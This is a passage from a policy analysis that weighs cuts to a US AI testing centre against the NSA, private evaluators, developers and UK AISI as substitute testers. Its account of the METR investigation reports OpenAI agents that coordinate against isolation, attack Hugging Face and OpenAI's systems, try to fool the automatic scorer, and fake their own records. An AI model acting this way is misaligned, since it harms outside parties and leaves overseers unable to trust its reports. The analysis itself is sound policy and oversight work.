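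The clearest commercial benefit comes from the centre's tests of Chinese models. The centre published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in September 2025, under a headline about "shortcomings and risks", and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. In the June letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd praised the centre for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones.

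Testing Chinese models requires almost nothing from American developers. The models are free to download, so the centre needs no agreement to test them and delays no American launch. Closing the centre would end a public service that helps American companies win customers, without removing any burden from them. An American company could run the same comparison, but few buyers would trust it to judge a rival.

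Buyers abroad may have similar doubts about an American government body that now reports only on the faults of Chinese models. A customer in Brazil or Indonesia could reasonably treat its reports as advertising, even if every number is correct. Publishing American results as well would make the criticism of DeepSeek more believable, so the June halt on reviews probably weakened the part of the centre's work that the administration liked best.

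Frazier also predicted that a weaker federal body would encourage the states to write their own AI laws, leaving companies with a patchwork of rules. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier models, but this does not confirm the prediction, because the institute survived the dismissals of 2025 and those states had other reasons to act. The state laws are why OpenAI now presents a strong federal centre as part of the solution to that patchwork.

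### An illustration of the costs and benefits

The effect of a voluntary test on a developer can go either way. A simple sum shows what it depends on:

net effect = (fall in the chance of a blunt intervention × its cost) + value of faults found − staff time − cost of delay

Suppose a new model earns its developer $20 million a day. A blunt intervention that takes it off the market for 19 days, as happened with Fable, costs the developer $380 million. The testers find faults that would have cost the developer $5 million, and staff time costs $600,000, as before. All these figures except the 19 days are assumptions. Only two inputs change in the table.

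| Effect of the test on the chance of an intervention | Delay to the launch | Net effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 5 percentage points | None | +$23.4 million |
| Falls by 5 points | 3 days | −$36.6 million |
| Falls by 20 points | 3 days | +$20.4 million |
| Falls by 20 points | 30 days | −$519.6 million |
| No change | None | +$4.4 million |
| Rises by 5 points | None | −$14.6 million |

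In the top row, the 5-point fall is worth 0.05 × $380 million, or $19 million. Adding the $5 million for faults and subtracting staff time gives $23.4 million. At $20 million a day, a delay of about 1.2 days would cancel that gain. Staff time makes little difference, because the top row would still be positive if it cost ten times as much.

Whether cutting the tester would help companies depends mainly on how long testing delays a launch and whether testing makes government intervention less likely. The Fable case suggests that it may not, because the government tested the model before launch and banned it anyway. If a test did not reduce the chance of a ban, as may have been true that summer, the developer in this example would lose money on any delay longer than about five hours. Testing could even make a ban more likely by giving nervous officials a list of flaws. If the same officials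 had routinely relied on the centre's advice, a test could have been worth a delay of several days.

Even so, a developer facing a negative result would not necessarily gain from the centre's closure. If the test is really voluntary, the company can already refuse it, and closing the centre only removes the option of taking it. If refusing is too risky, the pressure comes from the White House and the Commerce Department, which would keep their powers after the closure but have even less technical advice the next time a company like Amazon called. Cuts would help companies compete only if the tests were slow and compulsory in practice, and if the compulsion ended when the testers left. The events of June 2026 make that last condition very unlikely.

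The sum also leaves out losses to anyone but the developer. A fault that would cost its maker $5 million might cost hospitals and their patients far more if criminals found it first. The public may therefore need a test that loses the developer money, and a company that considers only its own losses will sometimes turn such a test down.

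## Who else could do the testing

A cut to the US centre (CAISI from June 2025, CAISSI since autumn 2026) would do less harm if someone else could run the tests that developers have little reason to run. The main candidates are intelligence agencies, private evaluators, the developers themselves and foreign institutes. A full replacement would need access to unreleased models and classified information, independence from the companies, and skilled staff. It would also have to last and publish enough for others to learn from.

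### Intelligence agencies

The Trump administration has already moved part of the work towards the intelligence agencies. Executive Order 14409, which the president signed on 2 June 2026, gave three departments 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the order's text. The main judge is the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks. The departments only have to consult the head of NIST, the centre's parent. The process has four steps, all voluntary for the developer:

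1. The developer asks whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides, using the classified tests and after consulting other officials.
3. If the model counts, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

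The tests cover only cyber abilities. The process would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a nerve agent, so the NSA would not do the work of the centre's chemistry and biology team.

In cyber, the NSA is a strong candidate because it has the classified facts and will not disappear after one bad budget year. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part. The intelligence agencies' influence also seems to be growing. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence leads the new group that coordinates AI policy.

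It is less clear whether the NSA has enough people who know how to test frontier models. Some officials told Gold that the centre was the only agency with the right staff, and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing money and does not make clear who should build the tests.

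The NSA doesn't depend on developers, but it has a different conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign computers, so it might want to use a software flaw that a model has found instead of getting it fixed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises another problem, that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers for money. But they depend on the Department of War, which the NSA is part of, so they would be a better check on developers than on the NSA.

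### The unpublished framework

The order also required a voluntary framework setting out how developers take part. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

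Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to see the US government's AI evaluation framework. The government released 132 pages but redacted nearly everything of interest, as screenshots in Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) show. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

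There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold, and some tasks might describe attacks that work. A foreign government could also learn from the threshold which attacks the NSA finds hard to stop. Companies may be more willing to hand over a model to an agency that is used to keeping secrets.

None of this explains why the framework is secret, since knowing how long a review lasts, who decides and how to object would not help anyone cheat. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the rules were large, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. In August, Gold found that even people inside the AI companies were confused about which models the government would review.

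Secrecy also stops other testers from learning from an agency's findings. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its finding that small token budgets hide ability, every other tester could check its own token limits. If the NSA discovered the same thing in a classified test, private evaluators might go on underestimating models for months. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could solve part of this problem, but outsiders can't tell how often that happens. In its June letter, the Office of Senator Budd added that open findings help researchers outside government monitor frontier AI.

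In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the NSA's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA may have good reasons to want a slower pace, but a company that disagreed would have no published rule to cite, and the public would have no test result to see.

### Private evaluators

The best evidence of what private evaluators can do comes from their investigation of a break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI allowed two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both private safety groups, to investigate. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

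The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had first reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. The investigators concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers better would not have removed that motive.

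In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had faked part of the record so that it appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes were small experiments and easy to spot, but they should worry anyone who tests agents, because testers rely on these records to find out what a model did.

All of this depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The company first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts. After the team raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and the number of transcripts rose to about 1,300. The extra time let the team correct at least one mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

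OpenAI also supplied about $400,000 of computing, or about $22,000 per person-day if all three people were on site for all six days. An evaluator that had to buy that much computing could not do many such investigations. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy. There was far too much material to read by hand, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the team found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

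The investigation had serious limits, which Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called "terrifying". OpenAI set the questions and the dates, and could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators could not query the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the activity. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says they agreed not to assess, among other things, whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were effective. The investigation also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

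METR disclosed in a footnote that its team knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions and said that OpenAI had not redacted anything else important to them. There is no sign that the report is wrong, but a developer can punish a private evaluator by not inviting it back. Government testers also depend on voluntary access, but a company that shuts them out risks annoying people who can restrict its products or propose a law.

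OpenAI has since offered longer visits. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. This is deeper access than most government testers are known to have had.

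The access OpenAI is offering falls short of the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but thought the company seemed to be retreating from that promise. One of the better terms, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), allows Apollo to explain publicly what it could not examine, so readers can tell a clean result from one based on a limited examination.

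Private evaluators are weakest on classified work. In the United States, an organisation usually needs a government agency to sponsor its security clearance, so private testers can do this work only if someone in government wants them to and can judge the results.

### Licensed auditors

One way to strengthen private testing is to make developers use it. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the centre would license and oversee "independent verification organizations" to audit models. Transformer explains that a frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

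This would reduce a developer's power to exclude all outside testers. The developer could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one, and if developers pay for the audits, auditors have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products.

Someone therefore has to check the auditors, which takes nearly the same skills as testing. Suppose auditors examine 20 models a year in cyber, biology and chemistry, for a total of 60 audits, and the licensing body repeats one in ten. It would run six tests instead of 60, but it would still need specialists in all three fields and people who could tell when an auditor had set the token budget too low. Licensing could save the centre a lot of work, but it is a poor reason to cut the centre's expert staff.

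### Developers policing themselves

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. In November, ABC News found that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

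Developers have advantages as testers. They see a model throughout its training, they employ more specialists than any government body, and they can stop a launch at once. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

Good access does not guarantee that a company notices trouble. Jackson and Ford report that an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. That may have been an ordinary mistake, but a company also has a financial reason to explain away worrying results, since taking them seriously can delay a product. An external auditor is only a partial answer if the company chooses the auditor. OpenAI has already published the areas it wants outside assessors to test and the principles it wants them to follow, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026,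 *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Time for repairs is reasonable when a flaw is dangerous, but it is harder to justify letting a company decide what its own examination covers.

Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But rivals rarely see each other's unreleased models, and each gains if another has to delay. The closest example so far of one company policing another is Amazon's warning about Anthropic's Fable, which led to the June ban.

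### Foreign institutes

UK AISI, with its bigger staff and published findings, comes closest to doing the centre's job already. A company that only wanted skilled outsiders to look for weaknesses could manage well with UK AISI alone.

A developer could not count on British test results to protect it from US government action. The US government banned Fable even though UK AISI had helped to test its safeguards. American officials who distrusted their own centre's advice would be unlikely to give more weight to a foreign government's.

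The US government would have even more trouble relying on UK AISI. The institute chooses its tests to suit British ministers, who may care about different dangers. Britain and the United States share a great deal of intelligence, but each decides what to hold back. The institute's access to new models is also insecure. In September, the White House asked developers to withhold them from the institute, and an administration that does this is unlikely to accept the institute as its main tester.

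Relying on one body would also leave no backup during a stoppage like UK AISI's nine-week pause after its July incident. Other countries' institutes are smaller and mostly lack access to unreleased American models. The EU AI Office has the legal power to evaluate those models, but the US government would be unlikely to hand its testing to a foreign regulator.

### What could move, and what could not

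Other organizations could take over much of the unclassified work if someone paid for it and developers allowed it. Private groups already build benchmarks, search for jailbreaks and investigate incidents, and Scale AI's chemistry test shows that a company can build much of a test itself with government advice. UK AISI maintains the software that many testers use.

Tests that rely on classified weapons knowledge, or that check whether a model knows state secrets, seem to need a government body. Contractors with clearances could run some of them, but officials would still have to supply the classified information and decide how much to tell the developer. Public authority is also necessary to license auditors, advise ministers before they restrict a model, and agree on testing methods with other governments.

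The centre's remit is unclassified evaluation, so some of the work that most clearly needs a government falls outside it. The NSA is better placed to do the secret cyber tests, which complicates the case for the centre. The centre's combination of roles is harder to replace. It has agreements with five competing developers, covers biology and chemistry as well as cyber, and can speak for the US government in public. The halt to its reports on American models has already reduced the value of that last role, and none of the four candidates could restore that value.

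| | NSA | Private evaluators | Developers | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Voluntary access, for up to 30 days | Whatever each developer allows | Full access, but only to their own | Voluntary access, which Washington has interrupted |
| Classified facts | Yes, strongest in cyber | Only with government sponsorship | Only what governments share | British secrets, and what Washington shares |
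| Independence | From developers, but not from the president | Weakened by the need for future access | None when judging their own models | From US politics, though it needs developers' goodwill |
| Skilled staff | Strong in cyber, unclear for wider AI testing | Strong but small teams | The most specialists | Over 100 technical staff |
| Publication | Very little | Yes, within terms agreed with the developer | Whatever they choose | Yes, without dangerous details |
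| Permanence | Secure agency, but a president can revoke the order | Depends on funders and invitations | Lasts while the company wants it | Growing budget, but no statute and British priorities |
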